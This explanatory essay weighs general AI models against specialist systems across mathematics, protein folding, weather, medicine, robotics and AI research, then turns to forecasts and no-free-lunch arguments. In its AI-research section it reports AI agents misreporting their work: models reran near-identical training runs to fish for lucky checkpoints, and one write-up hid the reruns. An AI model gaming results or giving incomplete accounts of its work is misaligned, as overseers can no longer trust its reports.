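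The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. Instead, Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A mathematician who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust Claude, or even understand the argument.

But the kernel can't tell whether a theorem means what its author thinks it means. A slip in the definition of a prime number, for example, could turn a famous conjecture into something trivial. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

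- Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

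AlphaProof and Claude used the same specialist tool, Lean, in different ways. AlphaProof learned by trial and error in Lean and could work only on problems stated in it. Claude learned from a broad range of text and code, and used Lean to write a proof that other people could verify. Claude's result surpasses anything a specialist prover has achieved, but it came from a general model, a specialist tool and a professional number theorist working together.

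### Proteins and weather

Specialist models still lead in protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 won the field's main competition in 2020 by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It has fewer than 100 million parameters, and DeepMind trained it in under two weeks on 128 chip cores. Producing the training data took far more work, as biologists had spent decades measuring the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from.

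AlphaFold's design is based on a lot of knowledge about proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold compares versions of a protein from many species to find such pairs, then works out the protein's three-dimensional structure. A language model could presumably learn some of this from sequences, but it would still have to write thousands of precise coordinates as text.

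AlphaFold has also become broader, though still within a single science. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it beat earlier tools that handled only one of these jobs. The wider range seems to have helped because all these molecules obey the same physics.

Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, has about 37 million parameters and was trained on 39 years of weather records. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. A chatbot that answers a question about next week's weather has usually looked up a forecast from a specialist system.

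A general model can also run specialist software. OpenAI says Astra can inspect data and explore results in the programs scientists already use. An AI scientist could therefore combine a general model that decides which protein to study with AlphaFold, which predicts the protein's shape.

### Medicine

In medicine, whether a general or specialist model does better depends on the task. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had specialised for medicine. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2 per cent without any medical fine-tuning, compared with 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM 2.

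A carefully designed prompting method helped GPT-4. For each question, similar solved questions were added to the prompt with worked reasoning. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options in different orders, and the most common answer was chosen. Its error rate was 27 per cent lower than Med-PaLM 2's. GPT-4 was probably also the stronger model to begin with, so the result doesn't show that medical training was useless.

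More recent figures mostly compare general models with each other. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinical questions, OpenAI reports 63.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5. Its table includes no specialist medical model. Doll and colleagues found mixed results when they tested German medical training, so there is little reason to expect that a specialist would win easily.

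All these tests use written questions. A program that looks for tumours in scans does a different job and may process thousands of images a day. A general model that does well on written exams could still be worse at that job, or too slow and expensive for it.

### Robots

A robot model can specialise in a task, a type of robot, or both. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration between Google DeepMind and more than 20 other institutions, tested specialisation by robot type. It pooled recordings from 22 types of robot and trained two models on the combined data, one with 35 million parameters and one with 55 billion.

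In laboratories with little data, the small model succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did worse than a model of the same size trained only on that laboratory's robot, while the large model roughly matched or beat the single-robot model. This fits the pattern for languages, in which transfer helps most where data is scarce and interference shrinks as models grow. But the large model had also learned from images and text on the web, so size may not be the only reason it did better.

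*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) tested a broader model, GEA, made by further training a general model for text and images. GEA could move objects, navigate, play video games and operate computer interfaces. It beat or came close to specialist systems on many benchmarks. In one simulated task, a robot had to move around an unfamiliar home and pick up an object. GEA succeeded 83 per cent of the time and beat a specialist that had the simulator's exact data on where everything was.

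GEA was bad at recovering from mistakes when it had learned only from recorded demonstrations. Student models that learn only from their teachers' finished solutions have the same weakness.

Simulated homes are much simpler than real ones. A robot also has to react within a fraction of a second, which favours small models. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly suggests that general models are now good enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether they are better than a model trained for one robot and one job.

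### Where general models remain unreliable

A specialist system often has to do the same simple task correctly thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general models do this. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

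The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three variations that need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one AI model had got it wrong during development, and an original only if at least three out of four people had got it right. They then tried every question six times on each of 18 models, without tools. From those attempts they calculated the chance of getting a whole group right, meaning four correct answers in a row on each of its four questions:

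| Model | Correct on a single try (%) | Whole group correct, 16 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.978^16 ≈ 70 per cent of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. These questions were hard to predict from results on similar ones. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one of them. A model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture may therefore still miscount them in the next.

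About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42 points in the mathematics and symbol manipulation group, but by only 3 points in the vision group.

People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly.

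The scores exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. But other tests confirm that vision is a weak point. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model tested failed the same 62 per cent of counting questions, even though GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 visual abilities. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests the ability to identify the larger shape or object formed by a set of small visual cues. Seven people averaged 66 per cent, while no model's median score across the 12 types of question was above about 8 per cent.

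None of these benchmarks included a specialist vision system, so they can't show that one would do better. A factory that needs to count bottles on a conveyor belt would still have good reason to test one. It can keep the camera and lighting constant, which removes most of the variation that makes these questions hard, and train a small model on that one view.

### Why general models overtook some specialists

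Two features of a field seem likely to help a general model. One is plenty of relevant text or code for pretraining, and the other is an automatic check on answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. The fields compare roughly as follows:

| Field | Plenty of relevant text or code | Automatic check | Stronger on current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Yes | Yes | General models |
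| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, for final answers and Lean proofs | General models, often with Lean or a harness |
| Written medical questions | Yes | Partly | General models, in the 2023 comparison |
| Chess and Go | Some | Yes | Specialists |
| Protein structure | Little | Yes, against measured structures | Specialists |
| Weather | Little | Yes, once the weather happens | Specialists |
| Robot control | Little | Partly | Unclear |

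The availability of written methods explains the difference between fields better than automatic checking alone. Specialists still lead in chess, protein structure and weather, even though answers there are easy to score. Mathematicians and programmers write down their methods as well as their results, so a language model can learn how to approach a new problem. A weather record contains only numbers, and nobody has written out the steps that lead from one day's air pressure to the next.

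The kind of computation a task requires also matters. A proof or a program is a sequence of symbols, which is what a language model produces. Predicting the weather means updating millions of numbers at once, and playing chess well means examining a huge number of positions. A small network or search program built for either task can do it with far less compute per answer than a language model. Even if a general model learned to match GraphCast's accuracy, using it to produce a forecast every six hours would probably waste compute.

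Specialists lost their lead fastest where it depended on a human-designed strategy that a general model could learn for itself. OpenAI's engineers designed a procedure for testing and selecting the programs o1-ioi wrote, and within a year o3 had learned to do part of this on its own. AlphaFold's advantage comes largely from measured protein structures and an architecture suited to them, and a general model can't acquire either by reasoning for longer.

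General models may or may not replace specialists in robot control. A general model can already plan a task such as picking up a cup, but written text contains little information about how hard to grip it. Robots are producing more recordings that could be used to train general models. Developers will still need specialists for movement if general models improve mainly at planning. But if general models also learn precise movement from those recordings, the lack of information in text will matter less than it now seems to.

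## Specialising in software and AI research first

In fields such as robot control, developers still have to collect data and work out how to train a model. AI might do much of that work if companies first make it very good at software and AI research. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress rely on this idea, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The argument has three steps:

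1. Code is easy to check and customers pay well for it, so companies can improve coding models quickly.
2. AI research involves a lot of programming, so better coding models speed it up.
3. Faster research produces the abilities that models still lack. It also produces better coding models, which speed up research again.

If this is right, a system that is narrow in purpose could lead to a general one.

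AI has improved quickly at coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Clark argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI research, because it writes the code and increasingly the tests that check it.

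The weakest step is from better coding to much faster research, because programming is only part of a researcher's job. AI researchers whom Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The last step is also weak, because some missing abilities depend on data from outside the computer. For example, better programmers could not have done much to speed up the laboratory measurements used to train AlphaFold.

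### How much faster coding speeds up research

Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so a project that used to take one unit of time now takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

and research as a whole is 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as fast. In general, if coding takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster,

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

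Further improvements in coding add very little, because coding now takes up only about 6 per cent of the remaining time:

| Change | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding 2 times faster | 1.25 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 1.56 |
| Coding 100 times faster | 1.66 |
| Coding 10 times faster, but checking the AI's work adds 0.1 units | 1.35 |
| Coding 10 times faster and everything else 2 times faster | 2.94 |

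Even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast. At 1.56 times the old pace, ten years of research would take about 6.4 years. That would be a big change, but research will keep accelerating only if AI also takes over the work that isn't coding.

The 40 per cent is only an illustration. If coding took up 80 per cent of the time, making it ten times faster would speed up research 3.6 times. The formula also applies only if researchers keep doing the same work. When code is faster to write, they may build tools or run analyses that they would previously have skipped.

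The speed-up in coding is also hard to measure. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR ran a more controlled test, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with only one task, and AI is unusually well suited to tasks like this one that have a clear number to improve.

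### Limited chips and the choice of experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and faster programming doesn't supply more of them. As a simple illustration, suppose the pace of research depends equally on labour and experimental compute:

pace = √(labour × compute)

If AI makes a company's researchers 1.56 times as productive but the company gets no additional chips, its research moves only 1.25 times as fast. This limit probably matters in practice, since OpenAI said in spring 2026 that it lacked enough compute for even its two main priorities.

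Better programming can relieve the shortage a little. If an AI agent makes a training script run twice as fast, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. Researchers can also test ideas on small models, although the results don't always hold for large ones.

Choosing better experiments saves compute too. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and one in 20 produces something useful. A researcher who could raise that to one in 10 would double the number of useful results without more chips. Forecasters call this skill "research taste". It is hard to train because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, whereas a program can check immediately whether code runs.

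### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI agents have already beaten human experts at some kinds of AI research, including speeding up the training of small language models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these tasks have a fixed measure of success, which lets an agent keep trying changes until the score improves. They wanted to know how agents perform on research that has no such measure.

In one experiment, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each received a central research question from one of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to produce a paper good enough for a top AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

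The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

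The study was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and harness doesn't seem to explain them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Epoch measured their results against SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

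On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by adapting existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. If people have to check everything an AI researcher reports, they lose some of the time that faster coding saves.

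Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. A lack of original ideas therefore can't be the whole problem. An agent may write code that runs but still be unable to make a new method work well, so "engineering" may be less automated than the first study suggests.

METR has found similar weaknesses in judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

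### Whether research has already sped up

Companies' own results are a more direct test, because they include people and AI working together. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's usual trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and investment. The calculation above would predict the lack of a significant speed-up if coding were a modest share of the work.

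A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting contributions that were judged too small to matter in the October report. The October report was at least based on measurements. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of Google reporting a crossing by late 2027 at about 30 per cent.

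METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic. Scores on AECI, the capability index, had been rising by about 15 points a year, but rose by about 29 a year from October 2025. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

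Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A program can check the answers to most of the tests in AECI, so a higher score is weak evidence of better research judgement.

Anthropic's acceleration may have another cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic may have sped up for the same reason as OpenAI, a year later.

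### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own codebase (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

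Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent. A year of progress at the old rate would raise that to 41 per cent, and a year at the new rate to 47 per cent.

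This looks like the acceleration that the coding-first argument predicts, but the lines don't show its cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong discussion, suggests that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have applied several delayed improvements and a backlog of unused compute within a few months. That would produce a steep fall in loss even if AI had done none of the research.

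The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while post-training produced most of OpenAI's progress. He adds that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens and the small test set could have distorted the measurements, but he doubts that the acceleration is just an artefact.

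A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a matching rise in abilities. Two capability indexes show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with better pretraining might therefore gain less from long reasoning than an older model did.

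### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had already been shortening its forecasts because of progress in coding, and it took METR's assessment of Anthropic as a reason to shorten them sharply. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

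In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts for a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

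Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Replacing 1.9 with METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, gives only 1.08.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the simple formula with labour and compute, it would take a 2.9-fold rise in productivity. They used several methods to get from today's speed-up to a date:

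| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
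| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic, so an error in either could shift several of the dates at once. The forecast also assumes that no company or government deliberately slows development, although Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown.

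The central assumption is that research taste will keep improving along with measured abilities. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI are the best evidence against it, but they used models that companies had released by the summer of 2026, whereas METR studied Anthropic's internal models in October. Owen and Bye themselves say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. In their previous model, Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and they were not sure why it was wrong. Progress may have been faster than expected, or METR's estimate may be too high.

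A date as early as 2027 seems to depend on most of these uncertain points turning out the same way. A moderate speed-up from coding needs far fewer assumptions and has much better support.

### Whether an AI researcher could be narrow

Some AI research is narrow. An agent that makes training code faster, or searches for settings that lower a model's loss, needs little knowledge of medicine or literature. Pretraining loss is a good target for such an agent because a program can measure it. A specialist could therefore speed up part of the research behind a general model.

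An AI that replaced a whole research team would need a much wider range of skills. Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Many of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw had little to do with programming. The agents managed their time and budget badly, ignored instructions, engaged only shallowly with earlier work and wrote unclear papers. Strong general models also still struggle with ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

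The researcher also has to recognise success in whatever field comes next. To improve a model's medical advice, someone has to design a test that separates good advice from advice that merely sounds good. An AI that knew only code could run the training but would need doctors, or another model, to judge the results.

Today's coding systems aren't narrow in this sense, because companies build them on models with broad pretraining. Pachocki argues that methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one model to predict a very large body of data. Experiments have found that training on code can improve other kinds of reasoning, but the models they used also had broad pretraining. A company that specialises in software first can narrow its post-training, practice tasks and products, but it will probably still need a general model to build on.

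## Arguments over which path leads to general capability

Researchers disagree about whether a broad model is the goal or only something to build on. Some want AI to specialise, some expect broad training at ever larger scale to work best, and some think a large collection of specialists could be as capable as any single model. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly just about what "general" means.

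### The case for specialising

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution fitted it to a narrow range of tasks, and people feel general because they rarely notice what they can't do. LeCun, a co-author, gives chess as an example. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many possible moves. If human intelligence isn't general, a company that tries to match the human range of abilities has chosen an arbitrary target.

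Their other main argument is that resources are limited. A system that divides its parameters and compute among many unrelated tasks has less for each, and the tasks may interfere with each other. They cite AlphaFold as a system that gained from concentrating on one problem, and think it very unlikely that a single AI could beat the best specialists at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

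People who expect breadth to take a lot of compute cite planning as one reason. A planning problem with 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100, about 10^30, possible states, and no known method is fast in the worst case. A system that only plans deliveries in one city can use the road map to ignore almost all of those states. But a general system could use the map in the same way, so the worst case matters only if the system has to handle arbitrary problems.

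Goldfeder and colleagues also think AI research has become too uniform, because most companies build language models that write one token at a time. They use a formula of LeCun's to argue that long answers from such models tend to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent for 10,000.

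The formula assumes that a model can't detect and fix its mistakes. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the formula would put the chance of a correct proof at about 1 in 24 million. But Lean reports errors as they occur, so the model can fix them and continue. The formula is a better guide to long tasks that nobody can check along the way.

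### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025. The Decoder quotes him as saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal system would be good at every possible task. Hassabis accepts that no practical system can be universal, because any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns.

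Hassabis calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He finds it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he also defended his claim. He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but for most problems they would be hopelessly slow. He then compared the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains:

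- The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each one is either on or off, a visual task with a yes-or-no answer is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions.
- A brain has about 10^14 connections. If 32 bits describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains.

Human brains can therefore perform only an extremely small fraction of possible visual tasks. The arithmetic is right, but almost all of those tasks consist of sorting random patterns into two random groups, which people have no use for. By the same count, every computer would be extremely specialised too. The count shows that no finite system is universal, which Hassabis had already accepted.

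Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines is no stronger. A 1980s home computer is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody would call it intelligent. Neither argument shows how much time, memory and data a system needs to learn the tasks people care about, which is what matters for AI.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also support specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of |Y| labels. The correct answers are a function f that gives each input a label, and every possible function is equally likely. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Then for every algorithm,

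expected share of wrong guesses = (|Y| − 1)/|Y|

If all functions are equally likely, the labels an algorithm has seen carry no information about the labels it hasn't seen. Each possible label for a new input therefore still has probability 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels, every algorithm is wrong on new inputs half the time on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories. Take two simple algorithms that both guess T on the first morning. After that, one always guesses the same as yesterday's result and the other always guesses the opposite. They make these numbers of mistakes:

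| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both are wrong 12 times out of 24. Each of the 128 possible algorithms for this problem gets one history completely right and one completely wrong, makes one mistake in three histories, and makes two mistakes in the other three.

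Now suppose the cook changes slowly, so the result never changes more than once in three days. That rules out only TNT and NTN. Over the other six histories, guessing the same as yesterday is wrong 7 times out of 18 and guessing the opposite is wrong 11 times, so a little structure is enough to make one algorithm better than the other.

### Why real problems are different

The theorem depends on averaging over every possible problem with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue.

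Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the theorems to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. He denies that the theorems are a reason to assume all problems are equally likely, but he also warns that knowing real problems aren't equally likely isn't enough by itself to choose an algorithm.

The equality between algorithms is easy to break. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses a version of the theorem for search algorithms, which look for the input with the best value. For a set of equally likely functions, all search algorithms perform equally well only if shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. With four inputs and two possible values, there are 16 functions and 65,535 non-empty sets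 of them, of which only 31 meet this condition. A realistic restriction, such as a limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring inputs, also violates the condition. Igel and Toussaint call the result a "free appetizer" because some algorithms must be better than others when the condition fails, but perhaps only slightly.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real problems from different fields have structure in common. They measured the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Real labels can often be compressed, unlike random ones, which hardly can be. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new data, although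 the tables had no spatial structure.

GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and this effect was stronger in larger versions. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a bias toward simple patterns can do well in many fields. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that an algorithm can beat chance if simpler problems are more likely, though they call their result extremely weak.

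A weaker form of the theorem does apply to real problems. Every algorithm that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every learner therefore needs some built-in bias, and Hassabis accepts this too.

The theorem compares learning algorithms, not finished models, so it still gives little guidance on whether to build general models or specialists. A specialized medical model and a general chatbot may both be transformers, the standard network design for language models, and may have been trained in the same way. The work by Goldblum and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it supports using one design in many fields, and a company could use that design to train a thousand separate specialists.

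The no-free-lunch theorem probably appeals to supporters of specialisation because it suggests that the total amount of ability is fixed. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates it with curves that show how well different classifiers do on each possible problem. The area under every curve is the same, including the curve for a general-purpose classifier, so any gain on some problems means a loss on others. But the areas can differ when only the problems people want to solve are counted.

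### When tasks have work in common

The argument from limited resources is stronger without the theorem. Whether the argument holds depends on how much the tasks have in common.

Suppose a developer wants AI for ten tasks, and learning any one of them from scratch takes 100 units of compute. Part of that work is the same for all ten, such as learning grammar. Ten separate specialists each have to repeat the common part, while a developer who trains on all ten tasks together pays for it once:

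| Part that all tasks have in common | Ten separate specialists | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 280 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 550 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 820 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Interference would increase the compute needed for joint training. If the tasks have 80 per cent in common, joint training still uses less compute than separate training unless interference adds more than 720 units, but that threshold falls to 180 units if they have only 20 per cent in common. In the ATLAS experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, joint and separate training for languages came out about equal, so the compute saving can be small even for tasks that seem closely related.

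Goldfeder and colleagues are right about a developer who needs only one of the ten tasks. A specialist takes 100 units of compute, and a general model takes at least 280. The exception is a task with too little data, where training on other tasks can make up for some of the shortage. Supporters of general models are usually thinking of a company that wants all ten tasks, whose specialists would have to share the same total compute budget.

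Split training, in which the specialists start as copies of one shared model, also takes 280 units if they share 80 per cent of their training. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach that adds a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. Their argument about limited resources is therefore a better reason to make the finished systems narrow than to make their training narrow.

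### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then slowed. Simpler methods that could use more compute overtook these programs and kept improving as compute got cheaper.

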